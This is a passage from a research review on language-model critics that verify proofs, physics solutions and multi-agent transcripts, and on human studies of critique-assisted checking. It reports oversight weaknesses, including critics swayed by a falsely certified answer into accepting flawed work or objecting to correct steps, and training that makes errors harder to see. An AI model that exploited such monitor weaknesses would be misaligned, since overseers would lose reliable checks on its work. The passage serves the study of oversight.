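If a critic is consistent, a stricter acceptance rule can reject more flawed proofs and only slightly more valid ones. Kong and colleagues ran their trained critic eight times on each proof and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight verdicts on each valid proof had been independent, only about 19% of valid proofs would have passed, so the critic evidently accepted mostly the same ones every time. It also accepted 15% of the flawed proofs in all eight runs, so repetition didn't catch those. The test had only 94 proofs, and these differences amount to just a few proofs.

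More specific instructions may be better than generally stricter ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) prompts the critic to check whether each condition of a cited theorem holds. In the remainder example above, this would lead the critic to the common factor of 4 and 6. The prompts also tell the critic not to demand that the author spell out every step.

They also propose a test for gaps, which counts a gap as an error if repairing it would need an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion. In the claim about primes, an author who doesn't explain why 8 divides the product of two consecutive even numbers has left out something a reader can supply without changing the theorem. But the only way to deal with 2 and 3 is to exclude them, which does change the theorem. A critic that applies this test can fill in routine details without giving the author credit for a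 result the proof doesn't establish.

### What has improved by 2026

Critics seem to have become better at noticing when a theorem doesn't apply. GPT-5.5 missed only one assumption error, and the MathCoPilot test included four correct rejections. Models that reason at length before judging are also much less likely to overrate a proof. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the Trojan-Bench proofs about two marks too high without reasoning, but slightly too low with it.

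Critics still miss incomplete arguments. The commercial models of 2024 scored lowest on this kind of error, and it still made up over a fifth of GPT-5.5's misses in 2026. VerifierBench showed that critics also still accept valid proofs more readily than they reject flawed ones. These results come from different tests and different models, so they can't show how much any one weakness has shrunk. Running PRMBench on current models would measure this more directly, although the errors GPT-4o planted in it may now be too easy to catch.

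There is less evidence about circular arguments and swapped quantifiers, because the main tests either group them with other errors or define them differently. Someone building a private test could write a few examples of each, along with correct versions of the same proofs. A critic that rejects the flawed version and accepts the correct one has probably detected the difference between them, which a rejection alone doesn't show.

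## Running a check on a long derivation

A critic checking a 200-step derivation has far more chances to miss an error or flag a sound step than one checking a short competition solution. Recent systems deal with this by breaking the check into small parts and reviewing the objections separately.

### The procedure

These steps combine methods from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*:

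1. Copy the statement, definitions and conventions from the original problem, not from the derivation. Then ask whether the derivation proves that exact statement.
2. Split the derivation into lemmas, and write out each one with its premises, conclusion and argument. Compare the result with the original, since a model that rewrites a proof can repair a mistake or add one.
3. List the earlier lemmas and outside theorems that each lemma uses. If a chain of dependencies leads back to its starting point, the argument is circular.
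4. Check the steps of each lemma, assuming that the results it cites are true. Confirm that each cited result says what the step needs and that its conditions hold.
5. Look for a counterexample to each lemma, starting with small and extreme cases.
6. Run code wherever a claim is computable.
7. Give each objection to a fresh critic, along with the full derivation, and ask whether the objection is real and whether it breaks the proof.

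The first step matters because a critic can approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one model writes and revises a proof while a critic reviews each version. They tried it on 30 open problems from mathematicians, who reviewed 21 of the results. Two of these solved an easier version of the problem. The critic is unlikely to catch this because it interprets the problem the same way as the model that wrote the proof. The person who posed the problem is the best one to ask whether the proof addresses the intended question.

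*Pseudo-Formalization* gives an example of an error the fourth step can catch. In a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, an early result shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treats this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The mismatch is easy to see when the early result and the lemma are side by side, but they are far apart in the full solution.

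Counterexamples can expose errors that careful human readers miss. One solution in Hard2Verify concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It claims that every interior cut runs all the way across the large rectangle. A 2 × 2 square with one 2 × 1 rectangle along the top and two unit squares below is a counterexample, because the cut between the unit squares stops halfway up and no three pieces share a corner. The benchmark's annotators had labelled this solution correct. *One-Sided Verification* changed that label and four others after a rereading of the test set.

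Code is most useful for checking specific claims. Testing a polynomial identity at a few random values will almost always expose it if it is false, and a computer algebra system can settle whether it holds by expanding both sides. In ProofCouncil, a separate model with access to such software found counterexamples to several intermediate claims. But failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a general statement.

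### Examining the objections

*One-Sided Verification* sorts objections into those that are not real, those that are real but minor, and those substantial enough to invalidate the solution. *Strict Step-Level Verification* also requires evidence for any claim that a step is wrong, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions fail. If the checker can't complete a difficult step, it leaves the step open. This helps a human reader see whether a step needs correction or more work.

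An objection is harder to judge when the proof relies on an unwritten convention. In one research proof, the checker objected because the proof didn't state that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts in that field take this for granted. The omission was real, but the proof was valid.

Of 21 research proofs, 10 were flawed. This step-by-step method rejected all 10, while a critic that read each proof as a whole rejected eight. The step-by-step method failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. With only 10 flawed proofs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 31%.

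Judging a single objection to a proof seems to be easier than judging the whole proof. One common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item receives a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *One-Sided Verification* reports that gpt-oss-120b's AUC on research problems rose from 0.68 for whole solutions to 0.90 for individual objections. However, another model decided which objections were substantial, so the second figure partly measures agreement between models.

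### The arithmetic of repeated passes

Suppose a critic misses 30% of errors and flags 5% of sound steps. On a derivation with 200 sound steps, one pass produces about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false objections.

Running the critic again should catch some of the errors it missed. If each pass misses an error with probability 0.3, independently of the other passes, then three passes will all miss it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.

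But some errors may be invisible to every pass. If *h* is the share of invisible errors and *q* is the chance that a pass misses any other error, then after *k* passes

share still missed = *h* + (1 − *h*) · *qᵏ*

With *h* = 20% and *q* = 12.5%, a single pass still misses 30%. Three passes miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%, and more passes can't bring this below 20%. The miss rate of a single pass isn't enough to tell which of these situations applies.

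The table compares rules for combining three passes. It assumes that false alarms are independent.

| Rule for keeping an objection | False objections on 200 sound steps | Errors missed, all independent | Errors missed, 20% invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass only | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Any of three passes raises it | 28.5 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| At least two of three raise it | 1.5 | 21.6% | 23.4% |

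Keeping every objection nearly triples the false ones. Requiring two votes removes most of them but loses much of the improvement in detection. The procedure therefore collects all the objections and then examines each one. If this step eliminates 90% of the 28.5 false objections, about three remain. It will also reject some correct objections, so someone should measure how often this happens.

### Are repeated passes independent?

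Repeated passes by the same model seem to miss many of the same errors. *Pseudo-Formalization* tested its method on 16 research proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One pass found 66% of the errors. Two independent passes would have found about 88%, but repeated passes found only 71%. These passes shared the same rewritten proof, which may have made them more alike. On published papers with known errors, however, each pass used a fresh rewrite of the paper, and eight passes still missed about 40% of the errors.

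Taking more votes on a whole solution has a similar limit. With false alarms held to at most 5%, *One-Sided Verification* found that gpt-oss-120b rejected 41.4% of flawed solutions to problems from the Putnam, a US university competition, with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. The method also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory, that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

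A critic's memory of earlier drafts can also affect its judgment. ProofCouncil's critic keeps its conversation with the author, which helps it follow revisions, but the system clears this history every three rounds. If this critic accepts a proof, a fresh critic without the history must accept it too. On one of ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, the critic with the history accepted the proof in seven rounds. Fresh critics rejected it every time, and the human referees later judged the proof incomplete.

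Fresh critics make mistakes too. On another problem, ProofCouncil accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim its references didn't establish, and the referees rejected the proof. When Schmitt and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 Pro review it, the model identified part of the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how serious the gap was only after it was given a human solution. On a third problem, the critic rejected every version, although the referees considered the final proof correct and requested only minor revisions.

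Checking a derivation with a different model helps more than asking the model that wrote it to check again. In *TCS-BENCH*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated checks rarely disagreed once it had accepted its own proof, so counting their votes could do little to separate sound proofs from flawed ones. Critiques by another model had an AUC between 0.854 and 0.896.

The researchers used these critiques to choose between proofs by two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One model wrote eight critiques of the other's proof. If it accepted the proof in at most four of them, the system submitted the critic's own proof instead. On their own, the two models solved 162 and 165 of 300 problems, and choosing between their proofs gave 213. Choosing a correct proof whenever either model had one would have given 217. An automated grader decided which proofs were correct, but the critics had no access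 to its decisions.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of 200 LeanPRM-Bench proofs. Each model mislabelled between about 20% and 28% of the proofs, so if their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong on fewer than one proof.

Bad labels could explain part of this overlap, because a wrong label makes every accurate critic look mistaken on the same proof. The earlier audits cast doubt on many of the error labels. At least two of the 26 proofs are labeled "correct", so the models may also share false alarms. Experts would have to reread all 26 to find out how many the models actually misjudged.

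Research outside mathematics gives a rough idea of how much agreement between models is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

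Adding a second model can still catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

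Varying the instructions is another way to make passes less alike. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used a model to search for prompts that helped gpt-oss-120b find errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. One prompt used critics' tendency to fill in missing arguments by telling the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Together, 12 prompts found all but three of the errors, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. This result is probably optimistic because the search used the same 140 proofs. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

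To judge whole proofs, Naik and colleagues developed a more balanced set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised the balanced accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of olympiad proofs.

### Rationing expert time

When a solver produces many candidate proofs, experts can't read them all. *One-Sided Verification* gives a formula for how much reading remains after a critic has filtered them. The expected number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is

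1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

Here *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, TNR is the true negative rate, and FNR is the share of valid solutions the critic rejects.

Suppose one candidate solution in 20 is valid. Without a critic, an expert reads an average of 20 solutions for each valid one. The last column below shows how many they would read on average with a critic that wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions and catches flawed ones at the rate measured on research problems. All results are for gpt-oss-120b, with false alarms held to at most 5%.

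| Method | Flawed Putnam solutions rejected | Flawed Hard2Verify solutions rejected | Flawed research solutions rejected | Expert reads per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Propose errors, then check each | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% | 8.5 |

In the second method, the critic looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with access to the full text. It then judges 16 times whether each proposed error is substantial. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and the critic rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

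The thresholds for this table were chosen using the test solutions themselves, which makes the results look better than they should. A more realistic test set the threshold on 100 other solutions known to be correct, so that the critic would reject at most one of them. On the Putnam test, the second method then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting on whole solutions rejected nothing, because even requiring a unanimous vote would have rejected more than one of the 100 correct solutions.

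A limit on false alarms makes sense when valid solutions are rare and losing one would be a serious loss. For someone who plans to build on a single derivation, a missed error may do much more harm than an hour spent on false objections, so they should set a lower threshold for flagging steps and examine more objections.

Experts can also save time by reading only part of a proof. *From Sorry to QED* (2026) presents MathEye, which starts from a Lean proof with gaps. It traces which claims depend on which, estimates how hard each unproved claim would be to check, and selects a minimal set that would complete the proof. It then shows those claims to a mathematician in ordinary notation. For an informal proof, the dependency list from the third step of the procedure can also narrow the expert's reading by showing which open lemmas the main result depends on.

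### When to stop

A confirmed error that breaks the proof is a good reason to stop checking, unless someone plans to repair the proof and needs a full list of problems. After a repair, the critic should recheck the changed lemma and everything that depends on it. A fresh critic should then read the final version.

Waiting until the critic has no more objections may take forever. ProofCouncil, for example, repeatedly rejected an essentially correct proof. Schmitt and colleagues also saw the author model get stuck trying to patch the same problem. Their system therefore limits rounds, time and cost. It spent about $350 per First Proof problem and solved six of the nine it completed, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four.

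The procedure in *Strict Step-Level Verification* stops and rejects the proof after five consecutive rounds without progress. A person using it would do better to mark the remaining lemmas as unresolved and send them to an expert. If repeated passes no longer find confirmed errors, a different model or prompt is more likely to find something new than another run of the same critic.

Two passes can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If one pass finds eight confirmed errors and another finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The passes have found ten different errors, which leaves about two. This assumes the passes are independent. The estimate leaves out errors that neither pass can detect, so the real number is probably higher.

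## Locating errors in physics, logic puzzles and agent transcripts

Most of the critics described so far check mathematics, where a reader can usually judge a step from the problem and the earlier steps. In other fields, a step may also depend on a physical fact, a diagram or the contents of a web page. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by searching the web, running code or sending messages, can also make a mistake that has no visible effect until many steps later.

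### Logic puzzles

The first widely used test outside mathematics was BIG-Bench Mistake, introduced by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. It contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order.

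In one example, the solver has to sort *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* alphabetically. Step 4 lists *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa* and omits *hypochlorite*. The final answer has all four words in the right order, so checking only that answer would miss the mistake. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, judged only 52.9% of the solutions correctly, even with the best of three prompting methods.

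The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistakes were. The model rewrote the wrong step until it got a different one, then continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. Restarting helped far more here than in the experiment by Yang, Bai and colleagues, probably because the steps of these puzzles are simple.

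Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that reasoning models are much better at spotting the mistakes. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict.

| Model | Brackets | Deduction | Arithmetic | Swapped objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, without long reasoning | 15.2% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% |
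| Qwen3-30B, with long reasoning | 38.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

The GPT-4 row makes the progress look slightly larger than it is, because GPT-4 was asked a single question about the whole solution. Asking about each step separately raised its average from 39.8% to 52.9%. The two Qwen models make a fairer comparison because they are the same size. Long reasoning made little difference on arithmetic and swapped objects but helped much more on the other three puzzles.

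Even o3 located fewer than two-thirds of the errors in word sorting. If many of these errors are omissions, like the missing *hypochlorite*, the result fits the earlier finding that critics have trouble noticing what a solution leaves out.

### Physics solutions, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much of a critic's apparent skill comes from knowing the right answer. They used 237 solutions to 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

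Eight critics, from small open models to Claude Fable 5, checked the solutions under several conditions. The table gives their average results. Balanced accuracy measures only how well they distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones.

| What the critic saw | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The right answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
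| The right answer, certified as correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the certified answer | 78.3% | 41.8% |
| One step at a time, with no reference answer | 61.4% | 19.6% |

Certifying the answer improved detection by about 16 points. Flagging every solution with a wrong final answer, without checking any of the physics, would do better still, with a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. However, this rule would miss all 24 errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

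The critics seem to have relied heavily on the same shortcut. When they were given the certified answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. The share they flagged of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers fell by 8.3 points, which could be due to chance. The prompt included a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only the certified answer. For 82 flawed solutions, the researchers certified the solution's own wrong answer as correct. The critics flagged these solutions at a rate 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a critic given no answer had found the exact location of the error, but it accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when the wrong answer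 was certified.

The researchers also paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong certified answer, which raised the share that the critic flagged by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the solution. This is a serious problem for human oversight because the reader receives a specific objection to a correct step.

The false certificate also affected stronger critics. Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy without an answer, 84.4%, but with the certificate it flagged only 19.2% of flawed solutions, down from 83.3%.

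Reference answers to physics questions can be wrong. Of 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles, for which 10⁶ and 10⁷ are both standard choices.

The fourth row of the table suggests getting the critic's verdict before showing it the answer. The first critique is also worth keeping, because seeing the answer led critics to withdraw some correct objections.

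Checking one step at a time was the least accurate method. The critic judged each step separately without seeing later ones, and making more judgments gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. With this method, the weakest critic flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged only about 3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of hiding later steps from the effect of making more decisions. The result still matters for stopping a model before it finishes, because the critic then has no later steps to read.

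The results for right answers with flawed reasoning are less certain, because there were only 24 such solutions, and in 22 of them the error was repaired, incidental or harmless to the answer. In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The solver answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass.

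### Geometry and facts missing from the text

Sometimes a critic can't tell whether a step is right because the text leaves out a fact the critic needs. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) let their critic answer "uncertain" in such cases. A small model solved geometry problems using a written list of the relations given in the text and diagram. For each of 195 problems, they selected one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The critic, GPT-5.4, read each of the 390 solutions separately, without seeing the reference answer.

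| Solutions | Supported | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (195) | 12 | 181 | 2 |
| Wrong answer (195) | 0 | 195 | 0 |

Common errors included invented relations and theorems used without establishing their conditions. Because the researchers selected the solutions, the 12 supported ones don't show how often the solver's reasoning is valid in general.

A second critic, Claude Fable 5, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 33 of 34 verdicts, and human reviewers agreed on all 20 they checked. These checks covered the overall verdict, so they don't show whether the reviewers would have chosen the same first wrong step.

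The critic probably used "uncertain" too rarely. It returned that verdict only twice, although about 12% of its refutations, or roughly 45 solutions, involved facts that the written description didn't fully specify, such as the order of points along a circle. Giving a critic the option to answer "uncertain" may therefore not be enough. Asking it to name the missing fact would let someone with the diagram resolve the question.

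### What counts as the wrong step in an agent's work

In an agent transcript, a step is one action or message. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12, but another misreads it at step 16 and leaves *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison. As a result, the final count at step 19 is five instead of six. The wrong count appears in the last step, but finding the mistake that caused it requires comparing step 16 with the table from step 12.

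A transcript can also contain mistakes that don't matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step *t* is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0,

where the later steps change to follow from the correction. This differs from the first error in ProcessBench, because a false remark that no one uses would count there but not here.

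*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, accepts it at step 6. Under the first rule, the decisive error is step 4, since correcting it would have prevented the failure. The paper places the decisive error at step 6, where the system missed its chance to recover. Its rule is useful for repairing a system's checks, but a critic trained on one rule will look wrong when evaluated under the other.

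### How well models find the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed transcripts from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest transcripts (93 to 130 steps), accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

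Current models are better but still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the shorter transcripts, which average nine steps. On the longer ones, which average 29, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the longer transcripts but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages imply that there were only 28 longer transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

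Smaller models' internal activations may contain more information about where an error is than their answers do. Asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B found the step with the error in at most 14.3% of the shorter transcripts. A simple classifier using its activations found it in 47.6%. The classifier was trained on labelled transcripts, so it may also have learned patterns specific to this test.

In DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, a model maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their source and forward to their effects. The table compares DeFA with asking the same model, GLM-5.2, about the whole transcript at once.

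| Method | Who&When, exact step | Within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

DeFA's large advantage on Who&When almost disappears when a critic only has to place the error within three steps of its true location. This tolerance is generous, since it can cover seven steps of a nine-step transcript.

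Scores on Who&When Pro are higher partly because of how its developers made it. They inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives much firmer evidence of what caused a failure than a person reading the transcript can, but planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, as with proofs.

Some transcripts are also harder to diagnose than they need to be because information is missing. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 failed runs with full records. A critic that could search these records found the exact step of the error 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs and had no information about the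 system. It therefore helps to save an agent's inputs too if a critic will examine its work.

### Whether critics trained on mathematics transfer

Some evidence suggests that skill at finding errors carries over between similar tasks, as with ThinkPRM's results in physics. For each of their five puzzles, Tyen and colleagues trained a small model on the other four and tested it on that one. On four of the five, it located more errors than a larger model without this training. On brackets, for example, it located 33.6%, compared with the larger model's 11.0%. But its best accuracy was 37.7%, and they estimated that repairing solutions would require about 60% to 70%.

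A model that judges arithmetic solutions well can still do poorly on other tasks. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the right verdict on 89.4% of the arithmetic solutions but only 30.7% of the word-sorting ones.

None of these experiments tests a mathematics critic on agent transcripts. Such a critic may transfer poorly because it would have learned to mark the first false step rather than the decisive one, and it might have no way to check what was on a website. Developers usually train on agent transcripts instead. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), for example, uses 3,400. A fair test of transfer would train a copy of a model on mathematical critiques, then compare the copy with the original on the same transcripts, using the same definition of an error.

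### When no answer key exists

Rollout labels need a known final answer, and the definition of a decisive error needs a way to tell whether a run succeeded. Many agent tasks, such as writing a research summary, have no single right answer. One substitute is a *rubric*, a list of claims that a good result must satisfy. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses tasks in which a language model checks each claim, and a run fails if it violates any of them. A critic can use the rubric to find which part of the result to trace backwards, but the judgment on each claim may be wrong.

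The method in that paper learns from successful runs, without step labels, and looks for the point where a failed run departs from them. However, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a method trained this way learns only what successful runs look like. It could flag a sound but unusual approach as an error.

Developers can sometimes test a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the system, though someone still has to decide whether the new result is better. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiments, this test raised accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3% when the right answer was available, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it wasn't.

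Long web searches lack the automatic checks that other methods rely on, so experts may have to label them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) provides 1,243 failed searches with expert annotations.

A failed run may not be the agent's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out the test and the computing environment as causes, for example by running the same work in a different environment. If the transcript doesn't establish the cause, the reviewer should leave it unresolved and record what information is missing.

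## Controlled tests of people checking mathematics with a critic's help

A critic can find errors without helping the person who reads its critiques. The reader may have already noticed the error, may not understand the objection, or may believe a false objection. Measuring the benefit requires comparing people who judge the same kind of work with and without critiques. Such experiments seem to be rare in mathematics. The most direct one used 64 multiple-choice questions, and a model's critiques led to only one or two more right answers.

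### Adding critiques to solutions

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself. Their 32 annotators had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or technical subjects, and answered questions from Chinese school mathematics exams. The limit was 20 minutes per question, but some average times reached 25 minutes, so the researchers did not enforce it strictly.

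Some annotators saw only the question. A second group also saw two proposed solutions. A third group saw the solutions and two critiques, each of which compared the solutions and gave its own answer. A fourth group also saw two critiques of those critiques. People wrote the solutions and critiques in the first experiment, and a Qwen model wrote them in the second. The second experiment used harder questions, so only the changes within a column are comparable.

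| What the annotator saw | Written by people | Written by Qwen2.5-7B | Written by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Two solutions as well | 82.5% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Two critiques as well | 90.6% | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Two critiques of the critiques as well | 93.8% | 54.7% | 65.6% |

Human critiques raised accuracy by eight points. Choosing the most common of the four answers shown would have given only 81.3%, so the annotators did more than pick the most common answer. But part of the gain came from the extra work that went into each answer, since a majority vote among annotators who saw only the solutions reached 86.6% with about the same total effort. The remaining difference is about three questions out of 64.

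The models' critiques helped much less. They added two right answers with the smaller model and one with the larger, and a further round of critiques lowered accuracy with both models. Reading the larger model's solutions had already raised accuracy by 25 points, so its critiques of those solutions added little.

With the larger model's critiques, the annotators' confidence rose from 3.38 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, although they gave only one more right answer.

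Annotators who saw the larger model's critiques were right 70.3% of the time, while the critiques themselves gave the right answer only 61.7% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying them. The models date from 2024 and had no special training as critics, so a current critic might help more. The annotators also chose an answer, which is a different task from locating an error in a proof.

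### Reading the solver's own reasoning

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's reasoning helps people judge its answer. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test and showed them answers to 40 competition problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without reasoning and eight with the model's reasoning.

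The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be due to chance. The reasoning helped language models acting as judges far more. When they had to judge without thinking first, it raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

Explanations therefore seem to help most when the judge couldn't have solved the problem alone. Wen and colleagues' annotators, who solved fewer than half of the harder questions unaided, also gained a great deal from reading solutions. If the same is true of critiques, a trial with easy problems will underestimate their value. However, critiques are written to find faults rather than to support an answer, so they may affect readers differently from solutions.

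### Expert graders and mathematics students

Expert graders could also use some help, as Zheng and colleagues found with ProcessBench's annotators. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection grade more than 5,000 model-written proofs. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, then

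0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. The real error rate is higher if judges tend to miss the same errors. Most of the disagreements came from an error that one judge had overlooked, which is the kind of mistake a critic could prevent.

After the judges had evaluated several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving them a summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, with a list of possible problems but no verdict. The judges reported that this made them faster and more accurate. The researchers didn't randomly assign the summaries, and they didn't measure the change in accuracy.

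Dekoninck and colleagues checked for deference by comparing the judges' grades with o4-mini's own verdicts. Agreement did not change significantly after the judges received the summaries, and the researchers conclude that the summaries introduced no bias. But agreement should have risen if the summaries had helped judges catch many errors that o4-mini had correctly identified, so the result is also consistent with the summaries having little effect on the grades.

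The human sessions in *From Sorry to QED* leave a similar gap. Undergraduate and graduate mathematics students answered yes-or-no questions about the unproved claims that the paper's system, MathEye, had selected. The 30 theorems came largely from graduate qualifying exams. Students needed a median of five questions and 184 seconds per theorem, and MathEye completed 28 of the 30 proofs. Five automated systems together completed nine, even when they could revise their work.

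The study compared the students' effort mainly by the number of questions, which careful selection reduced from 416 to 187. It also measured problems solved and time, but not how often the students' answers were right. This matters because the method can treat a student's "yes" as established in the rest of the proof. The answers also partly reflected the students' confidence, because the questions asked whether they could prove a claim.

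### Training that makes errors harder to see

How easily people can judge a solution also depends on how the model that wrote it was trained. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using solutions to school arithmetic problems. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors saw no critiques, and only the model's training varied.

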